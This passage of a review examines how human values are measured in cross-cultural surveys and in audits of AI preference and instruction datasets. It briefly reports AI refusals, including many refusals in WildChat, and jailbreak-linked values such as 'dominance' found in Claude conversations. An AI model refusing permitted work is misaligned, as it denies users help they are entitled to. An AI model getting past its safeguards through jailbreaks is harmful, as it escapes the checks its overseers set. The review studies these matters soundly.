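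The same review advises against comparing average scores across cultures on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which did not reach scalar invariance. The questionnaire worked satisfactorily within Japan, New Zealand, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. A researcher could therefore use it to study moral differences among Japanese respondents, but not to rank Japan against Russia on loyalty.

### The same value in different acts

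Even a scale that passes every test may miss the kind of difference Oyserman describes, in which two societies share a value but pursue it in different ways. In 2018 Hanel and colleagues studied "value instantiation", the way people turn an abstract value into concrete behaviour, by asking students in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom what behaviour exemplified particular values. The typical examples differed between countries in several cases, though they also varied a lot within each country.

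In a second study, students could match examples of behaviour to values even when only students in another country had come up with the examples. This suggests that the values had much the same abstract meaning across countries. However, all the participants were students, who may share more ideas across borders than other people do.

Such differences complicate the use of concrete questions to avoid the reference-group effect. An item about sending money home, for example, will have a higher intercept in countries where many people work abroad, even if families there are no more devoted than elsewhere.

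The matching results are encouraging for annotation guidelines, since annotators have to recognise a value in someone else's words, not think of an example themselves. If the definition of family duty mentions only living near one's parents, annotators may miss that value in a reply that advises the user to take the design job and pay for help in the bakery. They would probably understand an added example like this one, even if it came from another country.

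### Values that a list leaves out

Invariance tests, like factor analysis, can't reveal a value that the questionnaire left out. The best-known demonstration is the Chinese Value Survey of 1987, in which Bond and colleagues gave students 40 items based on values that Chinese informants considered basic.

The country averages formed four dimensions, three of which correlated with dimensions that Hofstede had found at IBM. The fourth had no counterpart there. The researchers called it Confucian work dynamism, and Hofstede adopted it as long-term orientation. It contrasted persistence and thrift with values such as respect for tradition. It also correlated with economic growth, so the IBM survey had missed something important. None of the dimensions from the Chinese list matched uncertainty avoidance, so that list was incomplete too.

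A list that starts from another culture may therefore also be incomplete, but comparing two lists can expose the gaps in both. Finding three related dimensions from such different starting points is also better evidence that a value is widespread than a translated questionnaire could provide.

A value that researchers first studied in one region may also be measurable elsewhere. Researchers have rarely studied filial piety, the duty of children to honour and care for their parents, outside Chinese-speaking countries. Yet, according to the scoping review, a scale for it reached partial scalar invariance across groups in Italy, Malaysia and the United States. Schwartz's list includes honouring parents under conformity and has no separate category for filial piety. In a dataset with many dilemmas like the bakery one, a label for filial piety would separate duty to parents from obedience to employers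 or the law, but annotators would have to learn one more category.

### Rebuilding one framework from another

Survey researchers who lack answers to the questionnaire they want sometimes try to reconstruct its scores from a different one. Dataset auditors do something similar when they convert labels from one framework to another. Howard, Su and Fraser (2026) tested a reconstruction of survey scores in *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models*. They wanted human survey data to compare with the values that vision-language models attribute to people in pictures.

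The second version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire covered 22 countries, while the latest World Values Survey covered 66. To use the larger survey, researchers had three language models assign each of its 239 substantive items to one of six moral foundations or to none. They kept the 88 items on which at least two models chose the same foundation. Agreement among the models was substantial (Fleiss' kappa, which extends Cohen's kappa to more than two raters, was 0.70), and human annotators largely agreed with the labels.

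Howard and colleagues then compared the rebuilt country scores with direct scores from the moral questionnaire in the 15 countries that both surveys covered.

| Foundation | World Values Survey items | Correlation with direct scores |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | 17 | 0.89 |
| Loyalty | 15 | 0.86 |
| Purity | 24 | 0.85 |
| Proportionality | 10 | −0.04 |
| Equality | 12 | −0.18 |
| Care | 10 | −0.52 |

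The study kept authority, loyalty and purity and dropped the others. With only 15 countries, a correlation has to reach about 0.51 in either direction to be significant, so the correlations for proportionality and equality are indistinguishable from zero, and the one for care only just passes. The negative correlation for care therefore needs to be replicated before anyone builds a theory on it. The three strong results may also not be independent. Religious and traditional societies tend to score high on all three values, so one broad difference between countries could produce all of these results.

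Research on the newer questionnaire found that countries differ less on care, equality and proportionality than on the other foundations. This may be one reason for the failures, since sampling error and differences in wording could outweigh the real differences. The two surveys may also ask about different things under the same name. An item about state support for the poor can reasonably be labelled "equality", but answers to it will also depend on how generous the state already is.

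In either case, agreement among raters about what an item means was not enough to make the rebuilt scores valid. An auditor who wants to convert labels between frameworks should first collect both kinds of score for some of the same people or countries and check each value separately, since an average over all six foundations would have hidden that three of them failed.

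## Dataset audits that start from a fixed list of values

A dataset can't fill in a questionnaire, so an auditor has to read its texts and decide which values they express. The quickest method is to fix a list of values in advance, label a sample by hand, and train a classifier to label the rest. The first large audit of this kind came from Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024), in *Value Imprint*. They examined three public datasets:

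- HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 169,352 comparisons, in which people picked the more helpful or harmless of two model replies
- WebGPT Comparisons, OpenAI's 19,578 comparisons between answers that a model wrote after searching the web
- Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, a set of 52,002 instructions with answers from GPT-4

### A list drawn from journals

Obi and colleagues searched nine journals for the phrase "human value". Most were philosophy journals, and one covered the social study of technology. They collected 2,361 items, then removed duplicates, anything that wasn't a research article, and anything unrelated to values in AI systems. They noted the main value discussed in each of the 120 remaining articles and grouped these values into seven categories. The last two columns show the results of labelling 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by hand.

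| Category | What it covers | Texts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | Getting information for immediate practical use | 2,403 | 36.96% |
| Wisdom and knowledge | Learning for deeper understanding | 1,999 | 30.75% |
| Duty and accountability | Obligations to society and at work | 619 | 9.52% |
| Civility and tolerance | Conduct and attitude towards others | 495 | 7.61% |
| Empathy and helpfulness | Understanding someone's plight and helping | 396 | 6.09% |
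| Well-being and peace | Health, happiness, security | 386 | 5.94% |
| Justice and rights | Fair treatment and rights of people and animals | 203 | 3.12% |

The list is mainly Western, as Obi and colleagues acknowledge. It is also based on what philosophers publish, with no evidence that ordinary people organise their priorities this way, whereas Schwartz at least checked his list against respondents' ratings in 44 countries. Information seeking was the most common category in the data but has the thinnest basis in the literature. The paper cites only seven works for it, most of them about utilitarianism and related theories, compared with 33 for justice and rights.

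Obi and colleagues defend their list by comparing it with Schwartz's, which they consider too general to describe what an AI system does. They have a point, since few requests to a chatbot concern hedonism, one of Schwartz's values. But almost any request to a chatbot is a request for information, so a category for information seeking will come first in any count, whether or not it is a value.

### Labelling by hand and by classifier

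The annotators were five researchers from India, Nigeria, Pakistan and the United States, all at one university in the American Midwest. After several rounds of discussion and trial coding, all five independently labelled the same 200 texts. Their agreement was 0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, which has the same scale as Cohen's kappa.

Colleagues who have trained together can apply the codebook consistently. The agreement figure is weaker evidence about rare categories, because a set of 200 texts would contain only about six on justice and rights. Having four nationalities in one research group also does not test whether the categories mean the same thing across cultures, which is the question measurement invariance raises for surveys.

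Obi and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on 80% of the hand labels and tested it on the rest, where it was right about 80% of the time. Its F1 score, which balances missed texts against false alarms and is 1 when there are neither, ranged from 0.63 for empathy to 0.88 for justice. In a separate check of 500 predictions, people judged 84% correct. The table shows what the classifier found in the full datasets.

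| | HH-RLHF, chosen | HH-RLHF, rejected | WebGPT | Alpaca GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that all three datasets lean towards the usefulness of information and under-represent prosocial and democratic values.

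Justice and rights account for 3.12% of the hand labels but only 1.76% of the classifier's labels for the same dataset. With 6,501 texts, the sampling error in the hand-labelled share is only about 0.4 points either way. The classifier's F1 of 0.88 implies that it found at least 79% of the justice texts in the test set, so its errors should not push the share below about 2.5%. The F1 score is uncertain because it rests on roughly 40 texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the hand-labelled texts were not typical of HH-RLHF, although the paper describes them as a random sample.

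The shares for the other two datasets are even less reliable. In WebGPT, 0.04% is about eight texts. A classifier that is wrong about one text in five could easily have missed several times that number, and this one was trained on conversations very unlike WebGPT's long factual answers. An auditor would have to correct for classifier error before comparing such small shares.

### What one label records

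Each text received one label, for the value the annotators considered dominant. A value that is often present but seldom dominant will therefore look rare. For example, a reply about the side effects of a medicine could serve both well-being and information, but its label would record only one.

The label often depends on the request rather than the reply. Obi and colleagues distinguish information seeking from wisdom by how urgent and specific the user's need is. They give a question about where to get a flu vaccination as an example of information seeking, and a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel as an example of wisdom. A different answer to either question would hardly change the label. In the bakery dilemma, annotators might file the request under well-being, or under information seeking because the user wants advice. Either way, both replies would probably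 get the same label, and the audit would not record the conflict between independence and family duty.

Without the two information categories, 2,099 hand-labelled texts remain, of which justice and rights account for 9.7% and duty for 29.5%. Justice is still last, but a reader would find 9.7% less alarming than 3.12%.

The labels also don't distinguish text that supports a value from text that violates it. One user in HH-RLHF asked how to make society less beneficial to women, and the chosen reply proposed changing the definition of a woman. Obi and colleagues rightly object to this reply, yet they count the text under civility and tolerance. Another user asked how to buy a slave, and the assistant asked whether the user was sure. They count that exchange under justice and rights. So a higher share for justice could mean that a dataset has more replies that defend people's rights, or only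 that more of its users asked about violating them.

### Frequency and reward

Counting value labels doesn't show which values a dataset rewards, even if the labels are accurate and directed. Suppose two datasets each contain 1,000 comparisons between two replies. In each dataset, 50 comparisons pair a reply that appeals to justice with one that doesn't, and no other replies appeal to justice. Annotators chose the justice reply in 45 of those comparisons in dataset A, but in only 5 in dataset B. Justice appears in 2.5% of replies in both datasets, so the count can't distinguish dataset A, which rewards appeals to justice, from dataset B, which penalizes them.

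Common values can be just as uninformative about what annotators prefer. If both replies in 700 of the 1,000 comparisons provide information, information seeking has a share of at least 70%, but those comparisons give no evidence that annotators preferred it. That evidence comes from comparisons in which only one reply expresses the value.

For WebGPT, Obi and colleagues classified only the first answer in each comparison, whether or not people had preferred it, so their figures cannot reveal a preference. Alpaca GPT-4-LLM has no rejected answers at all. For HH-RLHF they did report chosen and rejected texts separately, and the shares are almost identical. To interpret that, let N be the number of comparisons:

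chosen share − rejected share = (comparisons where only the chosen text has the label − comparisons where only the rejected text has it) / N

Comparisons in which both texts have the label cancel out. For wisdom and knowledge, the difference is 0.13 percentage points of 169,352 comparisons, or about 220. Where only one text had the label, annotators could have chosen that text 220 times and never rejected it, or chosen it 10,220 times (50.5%) and rejected it 10,000 times. The published shares are compatible with both, so an auditor needs the labels for each pair.

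The classifier also made the two shares more alike than they should be. It processed only the first 128 tokens of each text, or roughly 100 words. HH-RLHF stores each comparison as two conversations that are the same up to the last reply, so when the earlier turns fill that limit, the classifier gets the same input twice and returns the same label.

This truncation is probably not the whole explanation, because an audit with a different method found something similar. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o classify texts as supporting, opposing or neutral on eleven topics, such as immigration and the death penalty. They found that most chosen and rejected answers in HH-RLHF and in UltraFeedback, a preference dataset that relies on ratings from an AI model, differed only slightly, mainly in length, tone and style. Their labels improve on those in *Value Imprint*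 by recording whether a text is for or against something, but they don't record the values behind that position. Two replies that support immigration, one for the sake of fairness and the other for economic growth, would get the same label.

Frequency is more useful for instruction data, where the model imitates every answer. Bhatia and colleagues found that 72.3% of the relevant texts in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, were neutral, while 67% of those in the original Alpaca dataset supported the topic. Models trained on each dataset shifted toward its most common stance. But in a sample of 500 neutral WildChat texts, 62% were refusals and only 38% discussed several sides.

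Counts can also show gaps in coverage. Obi and colleagues argue that a model can't learn the many forms of justice from a handful of examples, however accurate the classifier is. That is a sound reason to collect more examples, regardless of what the dataset rewards.

### Merging three moral datasets into one

*A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning* (Zeng and Mai, 2026) turns existing moral judgments into instruction data instead of auditing general-purpose data. Its 421,662 samples, mostly in English, come from three sources. ETHICS has more than 130,000 examples based on normative ethics, the branch of philosophy that proposes general theories of right and wrong. UniMoral has dilemmas with two possible actions and ratings of each action under four ethical theories. Social-Chem-101 has everyday acts, people's judgments of them and the moral foundations involved.

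Zeng and Mai merged the sources in five steps:

1. They converted ETHICS into entries with a scenario, a framework and a label, where 1 means morally right and 0 means wrong. They reversed the labels in the commonsense part, which had used 1 for "wrong". They also split each utilitarian example, a pair of options, into one entry per option.
2. They split each UniMoral dilemma into one entry per action and theory. Ratings of 1 and 2 became 0, ratings of 4 and 5 became 1, and they discarded ratings of 3.
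3. They split each act in Social-Chem-101 into one entry for every moral foundation attached to it, and copied the same judgment to all of them.
4. They trained two classifiers to fill in the missing labels, so that every scenario would have labels from both normative ethics and Moral Foundations Theory.
5. They had GPT-5.2 write templates for requests and answers, and combined these at random with the entries.

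Each step can change what a label means. In the utilitarian part of ETHICS, one option is only less pleasant than the other. After the merger, the less pleasant option has the same label as a morally wrong act, so a dull evening and a theft could both be labeled 0.

The copying in step 3 is a bigger problem. Suppose someone judged that moving abroad without telling one's parents is hurtful, and marked the act as a matter of both care and loyalty. The merged dataset would contain two entries with the same rating, one for care and one for loyalty, although the person made a single judgment and never considered how much each foundation contributed. Among acts marked with both foundations, the two ratings would correlate perfectly because of the merging, which would mislead a researcher using the dataset to study the structure of moral values.

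It is also unclear what these ratings measure. According to the paper, the judgment is part of the scenario's text and also serves as its rating. If that were true, a classifier could read most answers directly from the text, but it did not. The ratings may come from "Action_agree", another field that Zeng and Mai list as important. They would then reflect how widely people share a judgment rather than how strongly an act involves loyalty or care.

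### How good the imputed labels are

The classifier's overall F1 for normative ethics was 0.91, with individual scores ranging from 0.79 for commonsense judgments to 0.97 for virtue. It also labels every scenario under a sixth, rights-based theory, for which the paper reports no score.

The moral foundations were much harder to predict. The classifier had to rate each of five foundations from 0 to 4, and Zeng and Mai tried seven versions. The best had a weighted F1 of 0.53, which averages the F1 scores for the five possible ratings and gives common ratings more weight. It predicted 54% of ratings exactly and 96% to within one point.

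The 96% is less impressive than it looks, because the ratings are bunched at the upper end. Zeng and Mai publish the weights they used in some versions to compensate for this. If those weights are inversely proportional to how common each rating is, as is usual, about 40% of the ratings are 3 and 31% are 4. Someone who always guessed 3 would then be exactly right 40% of the time and within one point 90% of the time. The chosen version scores 0.34 out of 1 on quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for such lucky guesses.

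These scores also come from scenarios whose foundations people had already marked. In Step 4, the classifier instead rates every ETHICS scenario on all five foundations, including irrelevant ones. Its training data contained only foundations that someone had considered relevant, so it had no examples of irrelevance to learn from and will rate even a parking dispute on purity.

No scenario has human labels from both frameworks, so Zeng and Mai could not check the conversion directly. Howard and colleagues could check theirs when they rebuilt foundation scores from the World Values Survey, and half of the foundations failed the check. Having people assign foundation labels to a few hundred ETHICS scenarios would make a similar check possible. Until then, users of the dataset would do well to separate the imputed labels from the original ones.

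### What training on the merged data achieved

Zeng and Mai fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on mixtures of their moral data and the instruction data for Tulu 3, an open model. Its average score on ten general tests rose from 68.5 before training to between 70.8 and 71.2 with every mixture, so the moral data did no visible harm to general ability.

The effect on values was measured by asking each model whether it agreed with a value, then having it choose between an action that fits the value and one that doesn't. An F1 score measures how well the two answers match.

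| Share of moral data in the mixture | F1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8485 |
| 10% | 0.8521 |
| 40% | 0.8486 |
| 70% | 0.8378 |

The best mixture beat the one without moral data by 0.0036. Each mixture had only one training run, so a gain that small could easily be due to the random order of the examples. The model trained only on moral data could not produce answers in the required format, so it has no score. Zeng and Mai warn that the results are preliminary.

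A larger gain would also be hard to interpret. A model that rejects a value and then acts against it is consistent, so a higher score would not show that the model had learned the moral judgments in the training data.

### Schwartz labels from a language model

Other researchers have used language models to map existing texts to Schwartz's ten values. This avoids inventing a list, and it is cheap enough to label hundreds of thousands of texts. In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) wanted to make predictions of people's judgments equally reliable for different values. They started from ValuePrism, which pairs about 31,000 situations with 218,000 judgments and the reasons behind them. They used GPT-4o-mini to score each judgment from 1 to 5 on every Schwartz value, and labeled the judgment with each value that scored 4 or 5. A text can thus have several labels, unlike in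 *Value Imprint*.

Ten psychologists then checked 300 labels for each value and marked 95% of the 3,000 as correct. This is good evidence that most of the assigned labels are defensible readings of Schwartz's definitions, but it doesn't show how many labels the model failed to assign. Suppose 10,000 texts in a dataset express tradition, and a model labels 2,000 texts as tradition, 1,900 of them correctly. Experts who checked those labels would report 95% accuracy, but the model would have missed 8,100 texts, and an audit based on its labels would put tradition at a fifth of its true frequency.

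The psychologists also saw each label before judging it, and accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at it independently. Only one psychologist checked each label, so there is no measure of how often two experts would disagree. An average over ten values can also hide a low score for one of them. If 80% of the labels for one value were correct and about 97% for the other nine, the average would still be 95%. A stricter test would have at least two experts label a random sample of texts without seeing the existing labels, and would report the results for each value.

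Agreement can be much lower when models label texts independently. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), two models labelled 43,165 Russian texts with Schwartz's values and chose the same leading value for 14,516 (34%). This was a hard test because one of the models could also answer "none", and many of the texts were abusive messages that may not express any clear value. The study kept only the texts on which the models agreed, which makes its labels more trustworthy. But these are the easy texts, so they can't be used to estimate how common each value was in the original collection.

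To make such labels more dependable, *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) has seven language models vote on the category that best fits a text at each level of a value hierarchy. A label stands if at least five models agree or if it leads by at least two votes. Otherwise the models vote again with a neutral option, and people settle the cases that remain. Voting removes the quirks of individual models, but not mistakes that all seven make because they learned from similar text.

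Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a text supports or opposes a value. Simple ratings worked badly. When several models rated the same texts from −10 to +10, some gave positive ratings and others negative ones for 48% of the texts. Some of these disagreements must be harmless, since a text that barely touches on a value might get −1 from one model and +1 from another. But the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 7.1 points, so many were substantial.

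Their alternative was to have models rank texts against one another, usually two at a time, and to estimate a score θ for each text from the results. For two texts, a and b, the model behind the scores is:

P(a ranks above b) = e^θₐ / (e^θₐ + e^θᵦ)

If the scores differ by 1, the text with the higher score should win about 73% of the time. Ranking reduced the reversals from 48% to 29% and the average gap from 7.1 to 2.8 points. Ranking helps here for the same reason it helps in surveys.

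The remaining 29% is a lot for an audit that must distinguish replies that support a value from replies that oppose it. The scores are also relative to a single value, so an auditor can use them to say that one reply supports benevolence more strongly than another, but not that a dataset supports benevolence more strongly than power.

In a study with 25 people, their choices matched the rankings in 85.3% of pairs. Like the psychologists' verdicts, this is evidence that the labels describe the text accurately. Neither study asked the people who originally chose or wrote the texts what mattered to them, so the labels still don't explain why an annotator chose a text.

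Audits are also harder when a dataset mixes human and synthetic text. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked which of Schwartz's values were present in 588 morals that people had drawn from stories and 392 that language models had written. Both found values more often in the morals written by language models. Language models may moralise more, or they may state values in words that other language models recognise easily. *Lessons Without Borders?* warns against treating the labels as ground truth. An auditor who did so might conclude that the synthetic part of a dataset expressed more values when it only expressed them more explicitly.

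### Audits of current instruction mixtures

HH-RLHF, WebGPT and Alpaca are several years old, and developers now train open models on much larger mixtures. No published audit appears to apply a general list of values to a current open instruction mixture. The closest work, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025), examines political content in the instruction and preference data for OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

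| | Texts | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction data | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.3 |
| Preference data | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.5 |

The imbalance is large, and the audit may underestimate the left-leaning share, because the classifier missed more left-leaning than right-leaning texts in tests. Ceron and colleagues also compared the data with the model's answers on eight policy issues. After instruction training, the two correlated at 0.96. But the model's answers already correlated at about 0.92 with the much larger body of text from its initial training, which leaned the same way, so the instruction data need not be the cause. For the preference data, the audit reports only one combined share per leaning, so it does not show whether annotators or AI judges favoured either side.

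The earlier *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) searched Tulu, an older instruction mixture, and UltraFeedback for opinions on 32 US Supreme Court cases, but found relevant texts for only 15 of the cases in Tulu and 10 in UltraFeedback. It found no significant correlation between the opinions in these texts and the model's leanings.

Anyone who repeats *Value Imprint* on a current mixture should expect the same shortage. A random sample of 6,501 texts from OLMo 3's instruction data would include about 170 with a political leaning, and only about 23 of those would lean right. It would be more efficient to search for relevant texts first, as Bhatia and colleagues did, and label a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the search missed.

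## Studies that derive value categories from feedback and conversations

None of the seven categories in *Value Imprint* covers a dislike of refusals, even if that dislike strongly influenced annotators' choices. To find such preferences, some researchers use a statistical method or a language model to derive categories from the texts.

### Finding features in preference data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for recurring differences between the two replies in a comparison, then checked which differences predict the annotator's choice. Their method has four steps:

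1. An embedding model turns each reply into a list of 1,536 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Subtracting one list from the other describes how the replies differ, but in numbers that nobody can interpret.
2. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, compresses this difference into 32 new numbers, called features, and tries to rebuild the original difference from them. Only about four features per comparison can be other than zero, so each tends to specialise in one recurring difference, such as the use of emojis. A feature's sign shows which reply has more of it.
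3. GPT-5 reads five comparisons with high values on a feature and describes what distinguishes the replies. GPT-5 mini applies the description to 300 other comparisons, and the feature stays only if these judgments correlate significantly with its values. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.
4. A logistic regression estimates how each remaining feature is related to the chance that a reply wins.

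For replies A and B, the regression is:

Pr(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value, ℓ is the difference in word count, and σ converts any number into a probability. A positive β means that annotators tended to choose the reply with more of the feature, after allowing for length. The feature may not be the reason for their choice, since it may only accompany something else they liked.

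Researchers have to choose the number of categories because the data don't determine it. In one dataset, using 32 features yielded 24 that were distinct and well described, while using 128 yielded 72. Movva and colleagues chose 32 because a larger share of the extra features were redundant and adding them didn't improve predictions. That is sensible for explaining most choices, but the features they left out could include a value that matters in only a few comparisons.

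### What a dataset can measure

The first three steps do not use the annotators' choices. They identify what Movva and colleagues call measurable preferences, the differences between replies for which choices could provide evidence of a preference. The regression then identifies expressed preferences, the differences that predict choices.

Two of the datasets show that the source of the replies affects how they differ. Annotators for PRISM, a collection of human judgments of model replies, and for the newer Community Alignment dataset received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's replies came from 21 models and differed mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the topic. For Community Alignment, a single model was instructed to reflect diverse values in four replies to each request. Those replies differed more in content, for instance in whether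 they discussed social justice or the environment.

Recruiting annotators from many cultures achieves little if the replies they see all express the same values. Developers can check the replies for this before paying annotators to choose between them.

### Opposite preferences in different datasets

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets, after removing non-English text and questions with objectively correct answers. One came from LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two replies side by side and vote (*Who Defines "Best"?*, 2026). Another used Reddit comments, which other readers vote on. Besides those in the table, the other two were PKU-SafeRLHF and the preference data for Tulu 3.

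| Dataset | Feature of a reply | Change in win rate, in points | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking for clarification | +7 | 24% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Won't give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
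| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 | 15% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The change in win rate is the win rate of replies that have more of a feature than their rival, minus the win rate of replies that have less. For refusals on LMArena the change is −31 points, which means users choose the refusing reply about 34.5% of the time and its rival about 65.5%.

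Annoyance at unhelpful answers could explain part of this, but the comparisons with the highest values on this feature mostly paired a correct refusal of a toxic request with a reply that complied. LMArena users also voted against replies that avoided sexual content, and this effect remained after Movva and colleagues removed all comparisons with an explicit refusal. HH-RLHF annotators, by contrast, preferred replies that deflected unethical requests, so merging the two datasets would train a model on contradictory signals.

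Movva and colleagues compared five datasets directly by using GPT-5 mini to look for the same features in 10,000 comparisons from each. LMArena users strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any other feature tested. Flippant jokes made a reply more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena, and less likely in HH-RLHF.

The datasets differ in their people, requests, replies and instructions, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference. PRISM's annotators, for example, had instructions to raise contentious subjects such as abortion, where a joke is more likely to annoy people. The comparison is therefore not enough to conclude that these groups of people hold opposite values.

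Community Alignment's annotators tended to reject sustainable advice, and this result is an even clearer warning. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that the advice was usually irrelevant to the request. A model trained on these choices might still learn to avoid sustainability where it matters.

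The features explain some datasets much better than others. Movva and colleagues compared the features' predictions with those of a reward model, a language model trained to score replies as annotators would. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over guessing, but the figure was 93% for LMArena and only 30% for HH-RLHF. An auditor could therefore treat the LMArena features as a nearly complete account of what is predictable in its votes, but the HH-RLHF features leave out most of what is predictable in that dataset.

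Some Community Alignment annotators also explained their choices in writing, so the features can be checked against people's stated reasons, which was not possible in the audits with fixed lists. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four features active in that comparison. The chance rate, measured with four inactive features picked at random, was 33.3%. The features therefore capture some of the reasons people give.

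Most of the features in the table concern presentation or helpfulness, and few are values in Schwartz's sense. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences*, an earlier version of the study, found that five to ten concepts accounted for much of the predictable signal in each of six datasets. If most of those concepts are about format and directness, a taxonomy derived this way will include little about family duty or tradition.

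### Intended and unintended features in a reward model

In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) measured what a model learns from annotators' choices in the HH-RLHF dataset. They chose 19 text features by hand and used GPT-4 Turbo to label every text for them. Two features, helpfulness and harmlessness, were targets. The other 17 were "spoilers", such as eloquence and positive sentiment, which a reward model might learn by accident.

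They then compared two open reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One had trained on three other datasets, and the other on those three plus HH-RLHF. For each model, they fitted a regression to the scores:

score = α + β₁f₁ + β₂f₂ + … + ε

Each f is 1 if the text has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and α accounts for whatever the two texts in a comparison share. The coefficient β is the feature's "imprint", or how many points the score rises when the feature is present and the others stay the same.

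| Feature of the reply | Imprint without HH-RLHF | Imprint with HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | −0.85 | 2.09 |
| Helpful | 0.79 | 1.08 |
| Eloquent | 1.40 | 0.81 |
| Refuses the request | −0.12 | 0.61 |
| Breaks someone's privacy | 0.50 | −1.10 |

Scores run from roughly −7 to 7 in the first model and from −8.5 to 6 in the second, so the reversal for harmlessness is large. The changes for refusals and privacy also fit the preferences that Movva and colleagues found in HH-RLHF with a different method. Eloquence lost influence but still added three-quarters as much to a reply's score as helpfulness did.

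The figure for eloquence is the least reliable. When two smaller models labelled 1% of the data, their harmlessness labels largely matched GPT-4 Turbo's, but their labels for eloquence and sentiment were in some cases entirely uncorrelated with GPT-4 Turbo's. The features also did not include length, so the eloquence labels may partly reflect how long a response is.

Even after training on HH-RLHF, the reward model gave the rejected reply the higher score in 26% of comparisons. Revel and colleagues call this alignment resistance and suspect that it comes partly from noise in the human choices. GPT-4 Turbo's labels favoured neither reply in 73% of comparisons. Among the rest, the labels matched the annotators' choices in 86% of the comparisons that both reward models got right, but in only 34% of those that both got wrong.

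That pattern would also appear if language models shared a bias that annotators lack. But noise is plausible, because in many comparisons annotators have little reason to prefer either response. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) distinguishes topics on which people hold real views, such as how an AI should discuss a controversial celebrity, from exchanges like a greeting answered with "Hi there!". Annotators have to choose in both cases, and the dataset records both choices the same way.

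Separating targets from spoilers requires a value judgment. Readers in one culture might see deferential language about the father in a bakery reply as good phrasing, while readers in another would care about the deference itself. Revel and colleagues accept that the list of spoilers should depend on the dataset and cultural background. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids choosing features in advance by applying an autoencoder to the reward model itself, but someone still has to decide which of the resulting features are wanted.

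### Values in conversations with Claude

Researchers can also study what a finished model writes instead of its training data. Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Values in the Wild* (2025), using a random sample of 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025. They kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answers depended more on interpretation than on facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet took part in 91% of the original sample.

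The same model then read each conversation and named the values in it, in one to four words each. It counted values that Claude stated or implied, such as "personal agency" when Claude suggested that an unhappy employee reshape their role. To protect privacy, it counted users' values only when they stated them explicitly. This produced 3,307 distinct AI values and 2,483 distinct human values.

The two lists follow different rules, so they can't show whether Claude or its users expressed more values. Claude's side averaged 4.0 values per conversation and almost always had at least one, while the user's side had none in 54.9% of conversations.

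Huang and colleagues grouped the AI values with similar meanings into 266 clusters, then into 26, and finally into five, a number they had fixed in advance. A language model named the groups, and the researchers corrected the names by hand.

| Group | Share of all AI values expressed | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Practical | 31.4% | Efficiency, quality, getting things done |
| Epistemic | 22.2% | Knowledge, logic, accuracy |
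| Social | 21.4% | Relationships, community, respect |
| Protective | 13.9% | Safety, security, ethical treatment |
| Personal | 11.1% | Growth, autonomy, self-expression |

The most common value was helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, followed closely by professionalism. Three-quarters of the AI values, including filial piety, each occurred less than 0.04% of the time. Huang and colleagues found a rough equivalent for every value on Schwartz's list, but the practical and epistemic groups contain much that his list leaves out.

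Six people checked the extraction on 80 conversations that users had submitted as feedback. They accepted the AI values in 98.8% of cases and the human values in 93.8%. Unlike the psychologists who checked the Schwartz labels for ValuePrism, these reviewers were supposed to identify values themselves before judging the extracted ones. But here too, nobody tested whether two reviewers would agree. Conversations submitted as feedback may also be unusual, and 80 are too few to show much about how accurately rare values like filial piety are extracted.

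### What a deployed model reveals about its training

Anthropic trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and many of the extracted values fit that description. Huang and colleagues also found rare values such as "dominance" and "amorality", which led them to possible jailbreaks, meaning requests worded to get around a model's safeguards. Observation works well for finding such failures because one clear example is enough to show that a failure exists.

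Inferring a model's training from how often it expresses a value is much harder, because the frequency also depends on what users ask about. Suppose a model appeals to family duty in 40% of conversations about family and in no others. The value will appear in 2% of all conversations if 5% of them are about family, and in 6% if 15% are, although the model is the same.

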